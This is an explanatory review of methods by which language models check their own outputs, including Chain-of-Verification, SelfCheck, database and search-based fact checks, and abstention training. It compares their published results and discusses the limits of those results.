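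Asking a model to rate verification questions may not reveal which ones are useful. In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a model to write questions for checking claims against documents. When another model rated each question's relevance to the claim, it gave almost every question about 0.9 out of 1, even those that led to the wrong verdict. To measure usefulness, they instead had the judging model reach a verdict from all the answers, then judge again with one answer removed.

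| Verdict with the answer | Verdict without it | Type of question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Necessary | 1 |
| Right | Right | Redundant | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Neutral | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Harmful | −1 |

The Texas question would be harmful if the checker accepted the sentence without it. A set of questions gets the score of its worst question, so several good questions can't make up for a harmful one. This scoring can help train a better question writer, but it requires knowing the right verdict in advance, so a model can't use it to find which of its questions about a new draft are misleading.

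### Errors in the question, and claims without one

Factored answering keeps the draft out of the prompt, but a verification question may still repeat a mistake from the draft. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, give the example of the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. The question "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" is open-ended, but it presupposes that there was an Oscar that year and that a Bollywood film won it. The first Oscars were in 1929. A model that accepts the premise may invent a title, which will then look like confirmation of the claim.

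Recent models often accept false premises. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) used about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge to test models that write out their reasoning before they reply. The models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. The requests ranged from neutral questions to demands for an article with evidence for the claim, and the models did worst on the demands. Verification questions are usually milder than these demands, so the percentages may overstate the risk in Chain-of-Verification.

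Roy Dipta and Ferraro's remedy is to split the question further. The model first asks whether there was an Oscar in 1928, then whether a Bollywood film won it, and only then which film. This fits awkwardly with factored answering, because the later questions begin with "if there was" or "if yes" and so depend on earlier answers, which a prompt containing only one question doesn't include. Asking "Has a Bollywood film ever won an Oscar, and if so, when?" would avoid both the premise and the dependence.

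Removing premises from the questions has little measured benefit. Roy Dipta and Ferraro had reasoning models judge claims against supplied evidence, in nine combinations of test set and prompt. Giving the model a list of questions to guide its reasoning raised balanced accuracy in all nine, by 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. Rewriting those questions to remove their premises then had effects ranging from a 1.8-point loss to a 1.0-point gain. Adding a separate step to answer the questions often made the verdicts worse, and they suspect that mistakes in the answers caused errors in the final judgement. Chain-of-Verification depends on such a step, but its task is different because the model has no evidence to read and must answer the questions from memory.

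The planning step can also miss a claim. In the same study, a model judged that the questions covered 87% to 89% of the smaller claims listed in a test set of Wikipedia sentences. At that rate, a biography with 30 claims would have three or four that no question tests. The questions came from 2025 reasoning models that were given the evidence, so a model that plans from the draft alone may miss more.

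Whether an untested claim stays in the final answer depends on the final prompt. If the model revises the original passage and changes only what the verification answers contradict, the claim stays, whether it is true or false. Dhuliawala and colleagues also describe rebuilding the text from the facts that passed the cross-check, and a strict version of this would drop every untested claim, including the true ones.

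## How well Chain-of-Verification works on factual claims

In the original 2023 tests, Chain-of-Verification made Llama 65B's answers much more accurate, mostly by removing false claims. A 2026 test on newer models found almost no benefit. The difference probably depends largely on whether the model can drop a doubtful claim or has to replace it with the right one.

### The 2023 experiments

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In the first two, the model had to produce lists, first for 56 questions built from the database Wikidata, such as a request for politicians born in Boston, and then for the 55 requests based on Wikipedia categories. The third task used MultiSpanQA, a set of questions with several answers each, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year (Johannes Gutenberg, 1450). The researchers chose 418 questions with short factual answers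 and gave the model no documents to read. In the fourth task, the model wrote biographies, which the researchers scored with FActScore, the share of claims that a trusted source supports.

Llama 65B wrote and checked all the drafts. It used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next word, so its answers did not vary by chance. The table compares its unchecked answers with those from each variant of the method.

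| Task and measure | Unchecked | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor+revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists, precision | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% | – |
| Wikipedia category lists, precision | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% | – |
| MultiSpanQA, F1 | 39% | 46% | – | 48% | – |
| Biographies, FActScore | 55.9% | 60.8% | – | 63.7% | 71.4% |

Every variant improved on the unchecked answers, and the variants that hid the draft during the answering step beat the joint variant on all four tasks. On biographies, though, hiding the draft added only 2.9 percentage points. The separate cross-check of the answers against the draft added another 7.7, so it seems to have mattered more there than hiding the draft.

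By contrast, when Dhuliawala and colleagues asked another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, for a chain of thought by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, its precision on the Wikidata lists fell from 12% to 8%.

### What the revisions removed

Counting the right and wrong items in each answer shows where the gains came from. For biographies, multiplying the average number of claims by the FActScore gives a rough count of supported claims. Unchecked biographies averaged 16.6 claims, of which 55.9%, or about 9.3, were supported.

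| Average per answer | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists (two-step) | 0.59 | 0.38 | 2.95 | 0.68 |
| Biographies (factor+revise) | 9.3 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.5 |

Chain-of-Verification cut the number of wrong names in the lists by 77%, but it also cut the number of right ones by 36%. The trade-off was better in the biographies, where unsupported claims fell by about half and supported ones by only 5%. These are net changes, because a revision can add claims as well as remove them.

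The revised Wikidata lists were not very useful. They averaged about one name each, usually a wrong one, although a typical question had around 600 correct answers in Wikidata. The test was also too small to show which variant is better. Over all 56 questions, the unchecked lists contained about 33 right names and 165 wrong ones. The two-step variant left 21 right and 38 wrong, and the factored variant left 21 right and 44 wrong, so the two-step variant's lead in precision, 36% to 32%, comes from a difference of six wrong names.

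On the Wikipedia category lists, the factored variant kept nearly all the right entries, which fell from 0.55 to 0.52 per list, while the wrong ones fell from 4.05 to 1.52. (These counts imply a precision of 25%, slightly higher than the 22% that Dhuliawala and colleagues report.)

MultiSpanQA is the exception to the pattern of deletion. With the factored variant, precision rose from 40% to 50% and recall from 38% to 46%. Deleting wrong answers can't raise recall, so the revisions must have added right answers that the model could produce but had left out of its drafts.

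### How much the 2023 results show

With factor+revise, Llama 65B had a higher FActScore than ChatGPT (58.7%) and PerplexityAI (61.6%), which searches the web. But the other two systems wrote much longer biographies, with about 20 supported claims each for ChatGPT and 25 for PerplexityAI, compared with about 9 for Llama 65B. Length alone probably doesn't explain the difference. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut Llama 2 70B Chat's biographies to ten sentences, its score rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%. PerplexityAI was still more accurate on very rare facts, which a model is least likely to have learned.

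The experiments did not compare Chain-of-Verification with other methods that use the same number of model calls. Each baseline produced a single answer, while factor+revise can take more than 20 calls. A simpler method might do better with as many calls, such as having the model write several biographies and keep only the claims they share. In tests by Huang and colleagues, majority voting did better than debate when both used the same number of calls.

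The biography scores also depend on an automatic judge, and such scores can be fragile. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods for training models to be more factual, not including Chain-of-Verification, and applied them all to Llama 3.1 8B. None fully matched its published results, and on a common benchmark none was clearly better than the model without the extra training. Changing the judge or evidence source affected the scores more than any of the methods did. Most scoring systems also give credit for true claims unrelated to the request, and excluding these lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points.

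This is a reason to distrust the exact figure of 71.4%. The gain over the unchecked biographies is more reliable because the same judge scored both, but it would be overstated if the judge were more lenient towards the style of the revised text.

### A test on recent models

Polat and colleagues gave Chain-of-Verification a harder test in chemistry. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B answered questions about molecular formulas, space groups (which describe the symmetry of crystals) and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). The models then used Chain-of-Verification to check their answers from memory. Separately, the researchers tested a program that compared the models' claims with chemical databases. When a claim didn't match, the program gave the model the correct value and prompted it to answer again.

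The table gives the share of answers that were wrong, leaving out cases where the model gave no answer that the grading program could read.

| Type of fact | Unchecked | Chain-of-Verification | Database check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% | 4% |
| Space group | 5.8% | 6.0% | No significant change |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% | 24% |

The 29.5% corrects for a formatting problem. About a quarter of the Chain-of-Verification answers on formation energy used a minus sign that the grading program misread, which had made the method look worse than it was.

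A simpler self-check, in which the model criticised and revised its answer, did more harm. On formation energies, it corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong, raising the error rate from 31% to 38%. Chain-of-Verification at least avoided such an increase.

The test has some limits. Polat and colleagues used four calls per prompt, so the model seems to have answered all its verification questions together, as in the two-step variant. They did not test factor+revise, which had the best results on biographies in 2023. They also combined the results of all four models, although their error rates differed widely. GPT-5.5 got only 1% of formulas wrong, so it had almost nothing to correct, while Qwen3-235B got 46% wrong.

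The database check has similar limits. Its gain on formulas came almost entirely from the two open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek v4 Pro's error rate fell from 20% to 2% and Qwen3-235B's from 46% to 1%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell only from 10% to 8%. The same databases supplied both the corrections and the answers used for grading, so the program always had the right answer available.

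Verification questions also did poorly in a test with images. *When to Rethink* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on questions about pictures, science and tables. It found that checks based on questions the model wrote itself were generally less stable than direct yes/no checks, and that accuracy fell further as the model wrote more of them. In 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues had found that questions written by the model worked better than a fixed yes/no template. A model with only 3 billion parameters may write poor questions, in which case each extra question adds another chance of error.

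### Finding an error and repairing it

Polat and colleagues use a formula to separate two things that a check has to do, which are to find the wrong answers and to get them corrected:

e1 = e0 × (1 − rd × rp) + (1 − e0) × φ × ρ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|
| e0 | Share of answers that are wrong before the check | 0.22 |
| rd | Share of wrong answers that the check flags | 0.82 |
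| rp | Share of flagged wrong answers that the model then corrects | 0.97 |
| φ | Share of right answers that the check flags by mistake | Harm from false flags treated as negligible |
| ρ | Share of wrongly flagged answers that the model then spoils | Harm from false flags treated as negligible |
| e1 | Share of answers that are wrong after the check | About 0.045 |

The part before the plus sign counts wrong answers that stay wrong. The database check found and corrected 0.82 × 0.97, or about 80%, of the wrong formulas. The other 20% remained, and 20% of 0.22 is about 0.045, close to the 4% that Polat and colleagues observed. The part after the plus sign counts right answers that become wrong, which happens only if the check flags them and the model then changes them.

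The formula is exact by definition, provided the model gives an answer both before and after the check. It shows which stage is failing, but it doesn't predict how well a check will work. With the databases, models corrected 80% to 97% of the errors that the program flagged, for every type of fact. The share of errors that the program flagged varied much more, from 19% to 94%. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong. The program couldn't read the subscript characters in them, so it flagged almost none of these errors, and almost none were corrected.

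When a model checks itself from memory, correcting errors is harder than finding them. Polat and colleagues asked a leading model to judge the formulas without a database. It caught 71% of the wrong ones, and 86% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The models made most of their mistakes on rare or recently reported compounds, where 58% of formulas were wrong, compared with none for the best-known compounds. If a model never learned the formula of a new drug, asking for it in a separate prompt won't produce it.

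Suppose the check still flags 82% of the wrong formulas, but the model corrects only 10% of those. The error rate then falls only from 22% to 20.2%. If the check also flags 10% of the right answers and the model makes a fifth of those wrong, the error rate rises back to 21.8%.

An experiment on formation energies showed the same problem. Polat and colleagues added a second detector to the database check, which flagged an answer when the model gave different values on repeated attempts. The share of errors flagged rose from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate did not fall. The detector raised too many false alarms, flagging 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's right answers. It also could not supply the correct value, and only 46% of the flagged answers were right after the model tried again.

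Chain-of-Verification reduced the share of wrong molecular formulas from 21.7% to 18.8%. If it made no correct formulas wrong, it fixed about 13% of the wrong ones, compared with about 80% for the database check.

A model can still correct an error about a fact that it has learned but doesn't recall reliably. When Polat and colleagues had the models generate eight answers and selected the best supported one, the error rate for formation energies fell from 31% to 21%, slightly lower than with the database check. The right value was often among the eight. Verification questions can also help by prompting the model to recall something it left out of the draft, as on MultiSpanQA.

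### Why deletion is easier than repair

Errors in a list are much easier to fix, because the model can delete them. It can remove Hillary Clinton from a list of politicians born in New York without knowing who should be there instead, and it can cut a doubtful sentence from a biography in the same way. But if the whole answer is one molecular formula, deleting it leaves no answer, so the model has to supply the correct formula.

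This probably explains much of the gap between the 2023 and 2026 results, though the models and subjects also differed. For a question with a single answer, the equivalent of deleting a claim is saying "I don't know", which a model can learn to do. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this with VeriFY, a method related to Chain-of-Verification.

Each training example began with a model answering a trivia question. A stronger model then wrote a related verification question, which the first model answered without seeing its original answer. The first model used its verification answer to try the trivia question again, and a judge compared the two attempts. If they conflicted, the example ended with the model declining to answer. Altinisik and colleagues didn't train the model to write the wrong answers, so that it wouldn't learn false facts.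 After training, the model writes the whole sequence itself in a single reply.

The table shows the results of one version of this training on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, as shares of all questions.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Declined, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0% → 74.3% | 22.0% → 9.7% | 0.9% → 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% → 60.9% | 32.2% → 9.8% | 0.8% → 29.3% |
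| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% → 75.0% | 14.8% → 10.1% | 5.3% → 15.0% |

Wrong answers became less common mainly because the models declined more questions. This worked well for Gemma-2-9B, which avoided more than four wrong answers for every right answer it lost. Llama-3.1-8B lost about as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones, so whether it improved depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

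A simpler method, in which the model declined to answer whenever several sampled answers disagreed, worked almost as well for Gemma-2-9B, with 74.0% right and 11.3% wrong. It failed on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which answered only 14.8% of questions correctly, compared with 50.0% after VeriFY training.

### Answering the questions with a search

If a model lacks a fact, a search can supply it. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested using search to answer the verification questions but didn't test the idea. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) describes one such design for engineering documents. The model drafts an answer from retrieved documents, turns each claim into a question, and answers the question from the same documents. If its confidence in an answer is low, it searches and answers again.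 Any claims it still can't verify go to the user for review.

The large gains that Joseph reports can't count as evidence, because all nine figures in the main comparison also appear in the results that Dhuliawala and colleagues published in 2023, where the figures measure other things. For example, Joseph gives 55.9 as the FActScore for basic Chain-of-Verification, but in the 2023 results it is Llama 65B's score without any checking.

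*Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (García, Shi and Feng, 2025) also reports favourable results, but they need even more caution. The paper itself calls its experimental results "fabricated", and in its method the model only simulates a search and makes up plausible citations for its claims.

*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) searches for evidence without using verification questions. It splits a draft into atomic claims and finds passages about each one. A model estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and whether the passages agree with one another. The system combines these estimates into a probability that the claim is true. It labels the claim true if the probability is above 50%, false if it is below 50%, and unverified if it is exactly 50%, for example when the search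 has found no relevant evidence.

A second model then rewrites the draft. It receives the false claims with the relevant passages from the search, which it can use to correct them, and a list of the unverified claims. It corrects or removes the claims in both groups. The system checks the new version and keeps it only if the share of supported claims has risen. In one example this share rose from 42% to 93%, partly because the rewrite left out a claim that the system couldn't verify.

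Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that FactCorrector gets better results than two earlier systems, RAC and CRITIC. RAC corrects each claim using only the documents found for that claim, so it can miss relevant evidence found for another. However, the final scores come from the same type of fact-checker that guides FactCorrector's revisions, which gives it an advantage the other systems don't have. If this checker wrongly rejects a claim, FactCorrector may delete it and score higher as a result.

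A search also has to find the right fact. Polat and colleagues searched the databases by name and added the results to the prompt before the model answered. The search found all 141 compounds in the molecular formula test, and the error rate fell to 0.2%. But it found data for only 27 of 127 crystals and 23 of 101 formation energies. For rutile, a crystal form of titanium dioxide, it returned the space group of another form. On these two types of fact, the error rate hardly changed, and the models gave no definite answer more than half the time.

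When evidence for a claim is missing, a model may also cite an irrelevant source because its instructions require a citation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that combine language models with search, calls this false attribution. The irrelevant source makes the claim look more reliable than it would with no source.

Even a correct check may not improve the final answer if it misses the claims that the answer depends on. Polat and colleagues gave the models 52 tasks that depended on a fact in the databases, such as working out a compound's molar mass from its formula. Overall accuracy was about the same after checking the facts (80%) as before (83%). Of 205 flags they examined, 203 concerned claims that didn't affect the answer, and the program didn't check the arithmetic that followed. When they also checked the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%.

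### What a search costs

Checking a draft with a search roughly doubles the wait for an answer, according to *SoK*, because the model must finish the draft before the check can start. The financial cost depends on how much the system checks. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a system that splits a difficult question into smaller ones and uses web searches to test several possible answers against them. With GPT-5-mini, it cost an average of $0.45 per question, compared with $0.11 for a single attempt. Choosing among several attempts by majority vote cost $0.41, so most of the extra cost comes from making several attempts.

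A check that looks for a correction only when it finds an error can be cheaper than Chain-of-Verification. Polat and colleagues estimate that answering all their prompts three times with all four models cost $26 without checking and $46 with the database check. The database check averaged 1.75 model calls per answer and had to supply a correct value for only 17 of every 100 answers. At the same price per call, Chain-of-Verification's four calls would cost about $106. The database check saves money because a program can compare many claims against chemical databases without calling a model, but few other subjects have such complete and well-organised records.

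### Effects on creativity

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* that Chain-of-Verification slightly increased divergent creativity, meaning the variety and novelty of a model's ideas. They had expected methods for reducing hallucination to reduce creativity. For programming, they measured divergent creativity as the share of techniques in a program that did not appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. For stories, they measured the variety of word sequences.

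On the programming problems, Chain-of-Verification raised the score of the smallest model, Llama 1B, by up to 12.5% over its usual level. Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B gained 2% to 4%, while Mistral 7B's results ranged from a 3% loss to a 2% gain. On the stories, the two Llama models gained about 5% to 8% and Mistral 7B about 2%. Convergent creativity, here meaning solving the problem correctly within the given constraints, hardly changed.

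Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the verification questions lead the model to consider alternatives instead of settling on its first idea. But the method also gives the model a second attempt, so a plain request to rewrite the answer might have had a similar effect. The programming score counts unusual techniques even in programs that don't work, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better ideas.

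## SelfCheck: redoing each reasoning step and comparing

SelfCheck gives each solution a score between 0 and 1, and a program uses the scores to choose among several solutions to the same problem. SelfCheck leaves the solutions themselves unchanged. A model can't cut a wrong step from a calculation the way it can cut a doubtful sentence from a biography, because the later steps build on it.

SelfCheck tests each step for conditional correctness, which means whether the step is right assuming that everything before it is right. Miao and colleagues wrote one set of prompts, without worked examples, and used it for all their problems. Either the model that wrote a solution or a different model can check it.

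### Four prompts for each step

Each step goes through four stages, and each stage is a separate prompt.

| Stage | What the prompt contains | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Target extraction | The question and the solution up to and including the step | One sentence on what the step does |
| Information collection | The sentences of the question and the earlier steps, all numbered, and the step itself | The numbers of the sentences and steps that it directly follows from |
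| Step regeneration | The target and the selected sentences and steps, without the original step | A new version of the step |
| Result comparison | The new version and the original step | Whether the new version "supports", "contradicts" or "is not directly related to" the original |

The model gets only what the table lists from the other prompts, so it can't copy the original step when it writes a new one. Its only information about the original step is the target. To limit that information, the first prompt tells the model to answer in a single sentence and not to copy the steps.

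After the second stage, a program picks out the numbers in the model's reply and puts only the sentences and steps with those numbers into the third prompt. Miao and colleagues found that models usually did the first two stages very accurately. However, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that on formal proofs, models may recognise a valid step and still name the wrong premises for it. An optional extra prompt lists what each variable in the solution stands for, in case the selected steps don't explain it.

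The comparison needs a third result because two correct steps can differ. If the target is to simplify an equation, for example, the model may produce a different valid form. A program then reads the last line of the comparison and counts the word "support" as a pass, "contradict" as a fail, and anything else as unrelated. This rule is crude, since it would count a reply ending in "does not support" as a pass.

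A solution with eight steps takes 32 calls to check, or 33 with the list of variables. As with factored answering, many of these calls can run at once. The first two stages don't depend on each other, so the whole check takes three rounds.

### A circle with the wrong radius

Miao and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem about complex numbers, which have the form x + yi. The problem asks for the area inside the curve formed by all numbers z for which the real part of 1/z is 1/6. The model's solution correctly turns this condition into an equation:

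6x = x² + y²

In the next step, the model completes the square, which means rewriting the equation so that the centre and radius of a circle can be read from it. It gets this wrong:

(x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4

Multiplying this out gives 3x = x² + y², with 3x in place of 6x. The model then calculates a centre of (3/2, 0) and a radius of 3/2, and gives the area as 9π/4.

To check the faulty step, the model first describes its target, which is to complete the square and put the equation into the standard form of a circle. It then reports that the step follows directly from the equation 6x = x² + y² and from nothing else. The regeneration prompt contains this equation, the target and a definition of z. Half of 6 is 3, so the model adds 3² = 9 to both sides and gets:

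(x − 3)² + y² = 9

This circle has its centre at (3, 0) and a radius of 3. The centres and radii differ, so the comparison returns "contradicts". The correct area is 9π, four times the area in the draft.

The last two steps of the draft are conditionally correct, because a circle with the faulty equation does have a radius of 3/2 and an area of 9π/4. If every check works, SelfCheck therefore finds one contradiction in the solution, although the last three steps all contain wrong numbers.

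SelfCheck is less suited to catching a step that carries out the wrong plan correctly. Suppose a coat costs $80 after a 20% discount, and a solution finds the original price by adding 20% to get $96. The right answer is $80 ÷ 0.8 = $100. If the model describes the step's target as "increase the sale price by 20%", the new version will also give $96, and the comparison will miss the mistake. If it describes the target as "find the price before the discount", the new version has a good chance of exposing the mistake.

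### From step results to a vote

The score w depends on the number of contradicted steps, n₋, and the number of unrelated results, n₀:

w = 2 × sigmoid(−n₋ − 0.3 × n₀)

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It equals one half when x is 0, and the score is twice that value, so a solution with no failed checks scores 1. Each contradiction or unrelated result makes x more negative and lowers the score.

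| Results of the step checks | Score |
|---|---|
| All steps supported | 1.00 |
| One unrelated, the rest supported | 0.85 |
| One contradicted, the rest supported | 0.54 |
| Two contradicted, the rest supported | 0.24 |
| Three contradicted, the rest supported | 0.09 |

Miao and colleagues left the number of supported steps out of the score because including it would give longer solutions higher scores just for having more steps, and they consider shorter solutions generally preferable.

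In a weighted vote, each solution adds its score to the total for its final answer. Suppose a model solves the circle problem three times. One solution gives 9π and scores 0.85, while the other two give 9π/4 and score 0.24 each. A majority vote picks 9π/4 by two to one, but the weighted vote picks 9π by 0.85 to 0.48.

The result changes if each wrong solution has only one contradicted step, as in the circle example. Two such solutions total 1.08, more than the maximum score of 1 for a single correct solution. Even perfectly accurate checks therefore can't overturn a two-to-one majority when each wrong solution has only one mistake. Raising the penalty for each contradiction from 1 to 1.1 would fix this, because the two wrong solutions would then total just below 1.

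A heavier penalty would also make each false alarm do more harm, and false alarms accumulate over many steps just as they do over many claims. With the penalty Miao and colleagues chose, a correct solution with one step wrongly marked as a contradiction keeps about half its weight.

Tyen and colleagues saw signs of the same problem when they compared ways of asking a model to find mistakes. GPT-4 was most accurate, at 52.9%, when it gave a yes/no verdict on every step. Its accuracy was 43.4% when it also reasoned in writing about each step, and 39.8% when it read each solution as a whole. Across the models, the more text a method required, the more often they reported mistakes in solutions that had none. The effect of written reasoning also varied greatly between tasks. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 65% to 91% on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, but lowered it from 68% to 10% on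 logical deduction.

### Results from 2023

Miao and colleagues tested SelfCheck on GSM8K and two other sets of mathematics problems, MathQA and MATH. MathQA has multiple-choice questions, including some on geometry, physics and probability, and MATH has competition problems. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote two solutions to each of 500 questions per set and then checked its own work.

With only two solutions, a majority vote can't settle a disagreement, so it does no better than picking one at random. SelfCheck can improve on that only when exactly one of the solutions is right. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows how often SelfCheck picked the right one in those cases.

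| Problems | Model | Majority vote | SelfCheck | Gain in points (± standard error) | Right choice when one of two is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 71.7% | 74.3% | 2.8 ± 0.9 | 61% |
| MathQA | GPT-3.5 | 59.2% | 64.6% | 5.4 ± 1.1 | 70% |
| MATH | GPT-3.5 | 35.8% | 38.0% | 2.2 ± 0.7 | 59% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 87.1% | 86.9% | −0.2 ± 0.2 | 48% |
| MathQA | GPT-4 | 78.3% | 80.9% | 2.6 ± 0.4 | 74% |
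| MATH | GPT-4 | 47.9% | 51.3% | 3.4 ± 0.6 | 67% |

(The first gain is the published figure, although the two accuracies differ by only 2.6 points.)

SelfCheck usually did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. GPT-4's small loss on GSM8K means little, because only 41 of the 500 questions had one right and one wrong solution. Both models did best on MathQA, perhaps partly because Miao and colleagues used a few of its training questions when they wrote the prompts. GPT-3.5 sometimes checked GPT-4's solutions better than GPT-4 did, possibly because different models make different mistakes.

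SelfCheck needs many more calls than a majority vote. Checking ten solutions of eight steps each would take 320 calls. On 100 MathQA questions, majority voting stopped improving at nine solutions, while SelfCheck's accuracy kept rising as the number of solutions grew. Spending the extra calls on more solutions for a larger vote would therefore not have improved the vote's accuracy on those questions.

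The score can also filter individual solutions. As Miao and colleagues raised the score needed to accept a solution, the share of accepted solutions that were correct rose from 67.5% to 76.5% on GSM8K, from 59.4% to 82.2% on MathQA and from 34.6% to only 50.8% on MATH. Raising the threshold also rejected more correct solutions.

### Which part of the method helps

Miao and colleagues compared SelfCheck with simpler checks on 100 MathQA questions, using GPT-3.5. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%.

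| Method | What the model does | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-solution check | Judges the complete solution in one prompt | 55.0% |
| One-stage step check | Judges each step, with the question and all earlier steps in view | 57.2% |
| Direct error check | Judges each step, with only the selected premises in view | 63.1% |
| Direct error check with an example | The same, after reading one worked example | 64.2% |
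| SelfCheck | Redoes each step from the selected premises and compares | 66.7% |

Regeneration accounts for the smaller part of the improvement, although Miao and colleagues take these results as support for their view that models are better at generating than at checking. Narrowing the prompt to the selected premises coincided with a gain of 5.9 percentage points over the one-stage check. Redoing the step instead of judging it added 3.6 points, or 2.5 compared with the version with a worked example. The prompts also differed in other ways. For example, the direct error check told the model to look for errors in grounding, reasoning and calculation, while the one-stage check did not.

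The sample is too small to establish differences of this size reliably. For 100 independent solutions, the standard error of a balanced accuracy near 67% would be almost 5 percentage points. Testing several solutions per question would reduce the standard error, but by less than adding the same number of independent solutions, because solutions to the same question tend to contain similar mistakes. Miao and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison.

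All the tests were also mathematical. Miao and colleagues expect SelfCheck to work on other questions with minor changes to the prompts, but the comparison stage depends on differences that are easy to see, and its prompt includes an instruction to pay special attention to numbers. It is easier to see that a radius of 3 contradicts a radius of 3/2 than to compare two explanations of why a war began, which can differ without contradicting each other.

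### Has direct checking caught up?

The case for regenerating steps is weaker now than in 2023, because newer models are much better at judging steps. Part of the improvement came with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *ProcessBench* (2024) tested whether models could find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, and found that o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o.

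Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, used much harder problems. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to olympiad-level questions, and mathematical experts labelled all 1,860 steps. 29 models judged the steps directly, without regenerating them in separate prompts. The table shows the balanced accuracy of five of these models.

| Model | Judging every step | Finding the first wrong step |
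|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 49.4% |

The weakest models marked nearly every step correct, as GPT-3.5 had done with whole solutions in 2023. The best models did far better, although the task in the first column looks easier than SelfCheck's. The experts counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so a model that found the first error could also reject the steps that depended on it. SelfCheck has to find the step where the error began. GPT-5 found that step more often (76.7%) when it labelled every step and a program picked the first one GPT-5 had rejected.

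When Pandit and colleagues combined GPT-5's labels into a verdict on each whole solution, the verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. The closest comparable figure for SelfCheck is 66.7%, with GPT-3.5 on much easier problems. Direct checking by a strong model is now clearly more accurate than SelfCheck was with GPT-3.5. Redoing the steps might still improve GPT-5's verdicts, but Pandit and colleagues didn't test this.

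The models judged steps better when they reasoned for longer. Pandit and colleagues measured balanced F1, the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones. The score for gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5% at the lowest reasoning setting to 74.6% at the highest. Taking a majority vote over many quick judgements by a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, brought almost no improvement.

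Pandit and colleagues also asked whether solving is harder than checking. They had the three models that wrote the solutions judge their own steps. On most problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is only weak evidence against the idea behind SelfCheck, because the comparison favours checking. If 60% of a model's steps are right, it can judge 60% of them correctly just by approving everything. The result shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

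*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later gave the old idea some support. It had models judge 888 proofs of university-level problems and compared their verdicts with those of experts. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, but its reasons matched the experts' well enough for only 55.1% of the invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more lenient, accepting 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejecting only 37.9% of the invalid ones.

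GPT-5.5 also missed kinds of errors that it rarely made itself. When it wrote proofs, only 2 of its 94 failures were structural, such as an incomplete argument. As a checker, it accepted 25 proofs with structural errors. The two sets of proofs aren't fully comparable. For the checking test, Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which an automatic checker had given inconsistent verdicts, so the errors in those proofs were probably harder to spot than most.

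On the 31 problems that appeared in both tests, models that proved more of the problems also tended to reject more invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between proving and the overall checking score was only 0.21, mainly because some strong provers also rejected many valid proofs over minor issues.

### Checkers that solve the problem themselves

The distinction between judging and redoing is also less clear than it was in 2023, because models often redo the work when asked to judge it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and 14 open models on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model solved the problems and judged solutions from all the models, reasoning in writing before giving a verdict. Zhou and colleagues found that the checkers tended to work out their own answer and compare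 it with the one they were judging.

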